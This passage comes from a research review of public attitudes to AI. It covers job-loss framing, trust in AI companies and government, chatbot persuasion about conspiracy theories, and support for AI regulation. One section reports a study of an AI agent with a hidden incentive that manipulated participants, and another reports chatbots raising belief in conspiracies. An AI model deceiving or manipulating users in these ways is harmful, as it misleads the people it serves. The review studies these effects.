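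The researchers then ran an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with a similar sample of 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI replaces human work and others read that it creates work. Those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI's future.

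The finding makes it harder to interpret surveys in which people who distrust institutions also fear AI. Some of them may have first feared losing their jobs to AI and then lost faith in a political system that seemed unable to protect them. A regression that treats institutional trust as a cause of attitudes to AI will wrongly count this as an effect of trust on those attitudes.

The experiments compared news about job losses with news about job creation, so they can't show how much the first lowered trust and how much the second raised it. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* acknowledges that they also didn't examine why trust fell. People can lose faith in democracy without thinking any worse of AI companies. In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests that telling people AI's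 future depends on democratic choices could counter the effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

This result is a problem for campaigners who follow Trippenbach and colleagues. Messages about jobs did best in their test of what would make people act, but in Granulo's experiments a message about job losses made people less willing to engage politically with AI. These findings can both be true if people find such messages compelling but also discouraging. Trippenbach's focus groups suggest this, since participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

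### Learning about real deception

The experiment closest to a test of concealment involved a deceptive AI rather than a deceptive company. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants dealt with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive and tried to manipulate them. Those given an interface that exposed the agent's tactics rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among those without the interface, a large difference (d = −0.84).

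The people who trusted the agent less were right to do so, making this a clear example of distrust based on evidence. When everyone learned what the agent had been doing, trust in AI in general also fell in both groups. A scandal at one company could plausibly reduce trust in the whole industry in a similar way, but the experiment included no questions about companies.

### Conversations that raise or lower belief

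False evidence can also change beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. A second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims brought belief below its starting point.

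The chatbot had a larger effect, in both directions, on people who trusted AI more, and a smaller effect on frequent users of AI. Political identification, conservatism, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. The analysis also included conspiracy mentality for three of the four experiments, but the paper's main text gives no result for it.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that a chatbot lowered belief by 14.6 points among people who already believed a conspiracy theory, compared with 1.4 points after a conversation about something else. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers forbade the chatbot to use evidence. The chatbot worked better on people who trusted AI and on those who said they valued evidence over their existing beliefs, but political party made no significant difference.

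A chatbot might be less persuasive when the theory is about its own makers. In *Just the Facts*, even people with low trust in AI changed their beliefs by about 11 points, but a person who thinks that OpenAI hides dangers has a particular reason to doubt what ChatGPT says about the company.

### Whether traits changed the effects

None of these studies reports whether conspiracy mentality, authoritarianism or populism made people more receptive to a claim about AI, though some compared people in other ways.

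| Study | What changed the size of the effect | What made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Country, for whose interests the AI serves | Country, for autonomy |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Age, sex and 2024 vote, for some themes | None reported |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Familiarity with the subject | None reported |
| Hoes and Gilardi | None reported | None reported |
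| Granulo and colleagues | None reported | None reported |
| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | Trust in AI, use of AI, education | Political identification, conservatism, religiosity, age |
| *Just the Facts* | Trust in AI, open-minded thinking | Party, education, religiosity, age |

The two papers on conversations suggest that Democrats and Republicans are about equally persuadable when they hear the same arguments. If this holds for claims about AI developers, the party gap in trust that opened after 2024 would have more to do with what each side hears, and from whom, than with how open each side is to persuasion. But the participants discussed theories they had chosen themselves, with a chatbot that had no obvious party. A president's words might affect the two sides very differently.

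Zhao's experiments would have been too small to detect most moderators even if the team had measured conspiracy mentality. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a study needs the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. With two equal groups and standardized scores, the standard error of a moderator is roughly 2 / √N, so for 400 people the smallest detectable value is

2.8 × 2 / √400 = 0.28

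For the difference to be detectable, the effect on a person one standard deviation above average in conspiracy mentality would have to be 0.28 larger than the effect on an average person. With ShopWise's average effect of 0.59, that means an effect of 0.87 for people one standard deviation above average and 0.31 for people one standard deviation below. A difference of 0.10 is more believable, but detecting it would take 3,136 people across the two groups, or about 3,900 if the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80.

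### An experiment that would test receptivity

Researchers could run the missing test with existing methods. At least a week before the experiment, they would measure conspiracy mentality, authoritarian predisposition, ideology and populist attitudes, including attitudes to business leaders. Measuring these afterwards would be a mistake, because the conversations Costello and Pelrine studied also changed people's belief in theories that hadn't been discussed.

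Participants would then read one of four articles about a fictional AI company:

- a neutral account of its products
- a well-supported report that it hid a failed safety test, with internal records and an admission from the company
- an anonymous, unsupported accusation that it hid the same test
- a report that it published the failed test itself, before anyone else knew

Everyone would rate how likely it is that the company is hiding a serious danger. They would also rate their trust in the company and in real AI developers, to show whether suspicion of the company extends to them.

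Comparing responses to the well-supported report and the unsupported accusation would help separate good judgement from a conspiratorial habit. A careful reader should respond strongly to the report and only slightly to the accusation. If people with a strong conspiracy mentality respond about equally to both, they are reacting to the accusation itself and not to the evidence. If they respond no more than others to either, conspiracy mentality may explain who already suspects AI companies but not who comes to suspect them. The article about voluntary disclosure would show whether some readers treat candour as a sign of something worse.

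Highly suspicious people might start so close to the top of the scale that no article could raise their scores much, which would make them look unreceptive. Using a fictional company helps because nobody has an opinion of it beforehand. Scores in the group that reads the neutral article would show how much room is left for an increase. With four groups, detecting a moderating effect of 0.10 would take about 7,800 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited in total. Another pair of articles, one about fake videos and one about job losses, could test Stenner's prediction that authoritarians react to normative threats but not to personal ones.

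## Whether these traits predict support for AI regulation

Americans who distrust AI companies are more likely than others to want AI development slowed down. But in a survey of seven countries, people who distrusted technology companies were no more likely than others to say that AI needs regulation. These results probably differ mainly because the surveys asked different questions, since a person can want rules for AI without wanting its development slowed. None of these surveys measured conspiracy mentality or right-wing authoritarianism, so we can only estimate the effects of those traits from their links with trust and fear.

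### Trust and fear in an American survey

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. Respondents rated their agreement with six policy statements from 1 to 7. Three were about slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation, and three were about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

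The measure of trust in companies combined three questions, one of which asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. Policy surveys rarely measure distrust of AI developers more directly than this. Only one of the three questions in the measure of trust in government asked about trust. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The measure of perceived risk covered human extinction and harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations.

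The table shows how much support for each policy changes, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The researchers also controlled for demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
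|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23* | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.12* |
| Trust in AI companies | -0.27* | -0.14* | -0.11* | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technology | -0.37* | -0.18* | -0.39* | -0.16* |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49* | not included | 0.59* |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk is by far the strongest predictor, but this is partly circular, because someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction has an obvious reason to support a ban on AI smarter than humans. A tendency to agree with any statement could also have raised these figures, but it seems to have been weak. One statement supported government regulation to slow AI and another opposed it, so consistent answers would add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, an excess of only 0.15 points per statement.

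After controlling for perceived risk, people who trust AI companies are still less willing to slow AI down (-0.14), but no less willing to ban its most advanced forms (0.05). The difference between these coefficients is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A person who thinks AI companies are honest and careful may still want to ban a technology that nobody could control.

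Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may affect support for bans mainly through perceived risk. Fear of AI could also lead people to distrust the companies that build it.

### What the result about government means

According to the paper's abstract, people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only after controlling for other kinds of trust. Without controls, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (-0.05) or for bans (-0.01).

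The two results are compatible because people who trust the government usually trust AI companies too. The two kinds of trust correlated at 0.50, and trust in companies correlated at -0.41 with support for slowing AI. Controlling for trust in companies alone changes the coefficient for trust in government to

(−0.05 − 0.50 × −0.41) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.21

which is close to the 0.23 in the table. So if two people trust AI companies equally, the one who trusts the government more will tend to be keener on slowing AI. But a campaigner who looked for supporters among people who trust the government would find no more of them than elsewhere.

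The finding also depends on the two questions about power. When Bullock and colleagues used only the trust question, the coefficient for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the correlation before controls was -0.28. Much of the apparent effect of trust may therefore reflect a belief that governments can enforce rules on AI. People with a strong conspiracy mentality could easily see the government as very powerful but not at all trustworthy.

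### The seven-country survey

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that "AI requires regulation."

People who saw AI as more of a risk supported AI regulation more strongly than people who saw it as more of an opportunity, by 0.63 points. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly supported it more strongly than those who didn't, by 0.26 points. Trust in government and left-right ideology made no significant difference.

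The paper also reports no significant effect of trust in technology firms, but this finding is less certain. People with high trust in these firms scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, a difference of 1.7 standard errors. When the researchers instead compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everyone else, the difference was 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. In both analyses, people who trusted technology firms favoured regulation slightly more, the opposite of the American result.

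This table compares the correlations in the two surveys before any controls.

| Measure | Slowing AI (Bullock and colleagues) | Bans (Bullock and colleagues) | "AI requires regulation" (Lundgren and Tallberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Trust in companies | -0.41 | -0.26 | 0.04 |
| Trust in government, one question | -0.28 | -0.20 | 0.06 |

The different control variables can't explain the disagreement, because the correlations already differ before either team controlled for anything. The country could explain some of it. Americans made up 14 per cent of the seven-country sample. If trust in companies correlated at -0.41 with support among them, the other six countries would need an average of about

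(0.04 − 0.14 × −0.41) / 0.86 ≈ 0.11

to give 0.04 overall. This calculation ignores differences in the countries' average scores, but a positive correlation of that size is believable. In Brazil, for example, respondents slightly preferred rules written by technology firms to rules written by the government. A separate analysis of the American respondents would settle whether the country matters.

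The effect of the survey year is harder to assess. ChatGPT was only a few months old in mid-2023, and two and a half years later many more people had used such systems and heard politicians argue about them. This may have weakened the link between distrust and support for regulation, but nobody seems to have asked comparable samples the same questions in both years.

### Why the wording probably matters most

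People who agree that AI requires regulation may want different things from the rules. An enthusiast might want clear standards so that hospitals will buy AI products, and OpenAI has proposed standards for the industry. Someone who supports a ban or a slowdown, however, accepts that there should be less AI, or at least that it should arrive later.

Support came from different groups in the two surveys. In the seven countries, highly educated people agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation than people with little education did, by 0.66 points, and the gap between people with high and low incomes was nearly as large. In the American survey, education had no relationship with support for slowdowns or bans, and income had almost none. American women supported both policies more than American men did, but women and men in the seven countries agreed equally that AI requires regulation.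 Informed and well-off people seem most likely to agree in general that AI requires regulation, while worried people seem most likely to support restricting it.

The rest of Lundgren and Tallberg's study supports this interpretation. Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals, which differed in whether they aimed to promote innovation or people's safety, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Proposals aimed at safety were 12.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Education and high income were among the best predictors of agreeing that AI requires regulation, but the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs than among people with none of these.

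Agreement with regulation in general also doesn't rise steadily with fear. People who said AI was neither an opportunity nor a risk agreed with regulation 0.21 points less than people who mainly saw an opportunity. Many of them may have had no opinion. This uneven pattern helps explain why perceived risk has a correlation of only 0.11 with agreement, even though the most worried group was clearly the most supportive.

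Willingness to work with other countries at the cost of national sovereignty had a higher correlation with agreement, at 0.23. The two questions came one after the other and used the same answer scale, which may have raised the correlation. Researchers who study populists and AI policy should still measure this willingness, because a populist who opposes international rules might accept national ones.

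The trust questions also differed. Respondents in the seven countries rated their confidence in technology companies in general, which could bring to mind a phone maker or an online shop, while Bullock's questions were about the companies and people behind AI.

### Cultural values and political ideology

In spring 2021, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2023) asked 3,524 American adults both whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government". Support for careful management was high, but support for government regulation was more limited. The researchers also surveyed 425 students on an online master's programme who had just completed a course on AI. The students supported careful management more than the public did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but supported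 government regulation equally.

The researchers measured four values that they expected to influence these views:

- individualism, the belief that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society
- egalitarianism, a preference for more equality between groups
- a general aversion to risk
- techno-scepticism, which combines unease about new technology with the suspicion that it is more about profit than about improving lives

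Techno-scepticism comes closest to suspicion of AI developers, though it covers all new technology.

Together with demographics and the benefits people expected from AI, the four values explained 20 per cent of the variance in support for government regulation. Without the direct effects of the values, the model explained only 8 per cent. Removing the direct effects of expected benefits instead reduced the figure only to 19 per cent. So people's views on government regulation depended much more on their broader values than on whether they expected to gain from AI. A study of whether conspiracy mentality affects policy views would need to control for these values, especially individualism, which is partly an opinion about government.

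Older and more conservative Americans were less willing to see AI used, but also less willing to have the government regulate it. City residents and people with higher incomes were more supportive of both. Dislike of AI is therefore a poor predictor of support for government regulation.

The link between political ideology and support for AI regulation varies by policy. In Bullock's survey, conservatives supported bans slightly more than liberals did (0.11) but did not differ on slowing AI (0.02). When the researchers controlled for perceived risk, the link with bans fell to 0.04, which is not significant. This fits Castelo and Ward's findings. Conservatives who fear AI may find a ban easier to accept than a regulator with lasting powers, though neither study tested this.

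Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Neither Republicans nor Democrats differed significantly from other respondents in how much they worried about AI or supported its further development. The parties' trust in AI companies has since diverged, so a new survey might produce different results.

The study measured support for developing AI, not for regulating it, but the results again show that worry about AI and views on policy can differ. People who thought scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI were more worried about it. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with 0.22 points more concern but only 0.07 points less support for further development, so many people seem to want both caution and progress.

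Support for development was more strongly associated with experience with tools such as ChatGPT (0.86 points) and with the belief that Silicon Valley's innovators should be free to innovate (0.38 points for each point of agreement). The second association is not surprising, since that belief is nearly a policy view itself. Palm and colleagues also found that support was 0.22 points higher for each additional point of "trust in science." They measured this trust by asking whether science overcomes problems or creates new ones, so a person could score high and still think that AI companies lie.

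### Personality and strict regulation in New Zealand

The largest study of personality and AI policy used around 48,000 answers from the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study. Respondents said whether they supported strict regulation limiting the development and use of AI. *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence* found higher support among people who scored high on agreeableness, neuroticism or honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, and lower support among people who were more open to new experiences.

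All these effects were small, and in a sample of 48,000 people even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant. The findings are therefore better evidence for the direction of each link than for its practical importance.

Agreeable people, who were more likely to support regulation in the New Zealand study, also tended to like AI more in the study by Stein and colleagues. If both findings are right, the same kind of person can like AI and want strict rules for it. Christoph Bartneck, one of the New Zealand researchers, told RNZ (2023) that agreeable people might want regulation to make AI fair, out of concern for others, which doesn't require them to distrust anyone.

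Honesty-humility is close to the opposite of the Dark Triad traits, which correlate with belief in conspiracy theories. People drawn to conspiracy theories might therefore support strict regulation slightly less, even if they suspect AI companies of more wrongdoing. But this prediction combines two small correlations from different countries, which can't establish whether conspiracy belief is positively or negatively correlated with support for regulation.

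### What can be said about conspiracy mentality and authoritarianism

The surveys that measured these traits asked about AI but not about AI policy. For example, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* measured right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), but its outcomes were views of ChatGPT. Billet and colleagues came closer by asking about extreme measures, but AI was only part of one of the five risks they covered.

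Combining two studies gives a rough estimate of how strongly right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) predicts support for bans. The Serbian results on ChatGPT imply a coefficient of about 0.12 between RWA and the belief that ChatGPT is a danger to humanity. In Bullock's survey, the coefficient between perceived risk and support for bans was 0.59. If fear were the only link between RWA and support for bans, the coefficient between them would be about 0.12 × 0.59, or 0.07. This is only a guess at the scale of the effect, because it assumes that Serbians and Americans respond alike and that the two measures of danger are interchangeable.

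Authoritarians tend to favour AI that helps the police watch people, and their support for an agency that regulates AI may also depend on whether they respect its leaders. Asking them only whether AI needs regulation would miss this.

AI conspiracy belief is probably much more closely linked to policy views than conspiracy mentality is. Zhao and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.63 with seeing AI as a threat to society. If this perception correlates with support for slowing AI as strongly as perceived risk did in Bullock's survey, the indirect link alone would be 0.63 × 0.60, or about 0.38. People who think that powerful groups use AI to control the public have a specific reason to want less of it, unlike people who only suspect plots in general.

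### How a trait can predict suspicion but not policy

Conspiracy mentality could have a strong effect on trust and almost none on policy, because it may lower trust in companies and in government together. Suppose that each standard deviation of conspiracy mentality lowers both kinds of trust by 0.40 standard deviations. Suppose also that trust in companies changes support for new AI rules by -0.25 and trust in government changes it by 0.22. The total effect of conspiracy mentality on support is then

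(−0.40 × −0.25) + (−0.40 × 0.22) = 0.100 − 0.088 ≈ 0.01

In this invented example, conspiracy mentality explains 16 per cent of the variance in trust in AI companies and almost none of the variance in support for rules. A study would need about 54,000 people, more than took part in the New Zealand survey, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the total effect on support. Yet suspicion would still have changed many people's reasoning, because a suspicious person would think both that AI companies need stricter control and that nobody in government can be relied on to provide it. Measuring trust in companies and trust in government separately would reveal these two opposite effects.

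The effects need not cancel out in reality. Bullock's coefficients for slowing AI are similar to the invented ones, at -0.27 for trust in companies and 0.23 for trust in government, but trust in AI technology also had a coefficient of -0.37. Stein and colleagues found a correlation of -0.22 between conspiracy mentality and liking AI. If conspiracy mentality lowers trust in the technology by the same amount, the total becomes

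0.108 − 0.092 + 0.081 ≈ 0.10

so suspicious people would be slightly more in favour of slowing AI down. The effect through government may also be weaker than in the example. In the survey by Uscinski and colleagues, trust in government had an average correlation of only -0.07 with specific conspiracy theories. If conspiracy mentality lowers trust in government by 0.10 instead of 0.40, the total rises to about 0.17. That would be large enough to find in an ordinary survey, but still much weaker than the effect on trust in companies.

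The balance could also change after an election. A suspicious voter whose party wins may start to trust the government while still distrusting AI companies. Both attitudes would then make that voter more likely to support regulation.

### Which policies ask for which kind of trust

Support for one AI policy is weak evidence of support for another. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI that could feel and perceive. Eighty-five per cent agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, and 66 per cent agreed that governments should regulate such AI immediately. Only 31 per cent wanted governments to ban it, while 41 per cent disagreed. These questions concerned one unusual kind of AI, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds.

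Whom people trust probably affects who they want to write AI rules more than whether they want rules at all. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents with more trust in government had a stronger preference for proposals written by the government, and those with more trust in technology companies had a weaker one. Even those who trusted the companies most slightly preferred the government's proposals. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the findings are tentative, but they suggest why trust could have little effect on general support for regulation and still affect support for a particular law.

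Whether people object to technology firms writing the rules also depends on how AI is used. Across the seven countries, having firms rather than governments write the rules lowered a proposal's chance of being chosen by 4.6 percentage points for AI in policing and 3.4 points for AI in warfare. It made no significant difference for AI in the workplace.

Supporting a regulatory agency requires a lot of trust in government, because officials have to understand the technology, resist pressure from rich companies and use their powers fairly for years. Supporting a pause requires less trust, because officials mainly have to check that companies have stopped, but people also have to believe that someone will decide sensibly when to restart. A permanent ban removes the decision about restarting but still depends on enforcement, and a person who expects companies to hide dangerous test results may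 also expect them to hide a banned project.

Outside audits give a third party some of the responsibility for oversight, so they should appeal to people who trust neither companies nor officials, provided that these people trust the auditors. But if the companies choose and pay the auditors, a suspicious person can easily conclude that the auditors are colluding with them.

Disclosure rules seem a natural remedy for someone who believes that AI companies hide dangers, though whether they satisfy that person depends on who receives the information. Outsiders can look for gaps and contradictions in test results that companies must publish. When companies report only to officials, as with the report on the German wiki that the European Commission received, the public has to trust the officials as well.

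In the invented example above, this difference could reverse the effect of conspiracy mentality. Suppose that trust in government raises support for a powerful new agency by 0.40, but raises support for compulsory publication by only 0.05. If the effects of trust in companies stay the same, the totals are

agency: 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.40 = −0.06

publication: 0.10 − 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.08

so more suspicious people would oppose the agency slightly and favour publication slightly. A questionnaire that combined the two policies into a single score for "support for regulation" would find almost nothing.

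Ruth, the invented retired officer who respects authority but resents elites, might gladly make a San Francisco company publish its failed tests. She might want to know who was president before agreeing to an agency, and would probably reject an international one. These answers would be consistent with each other, but a survey question about whether AI requires regulation would record only that she agreed.
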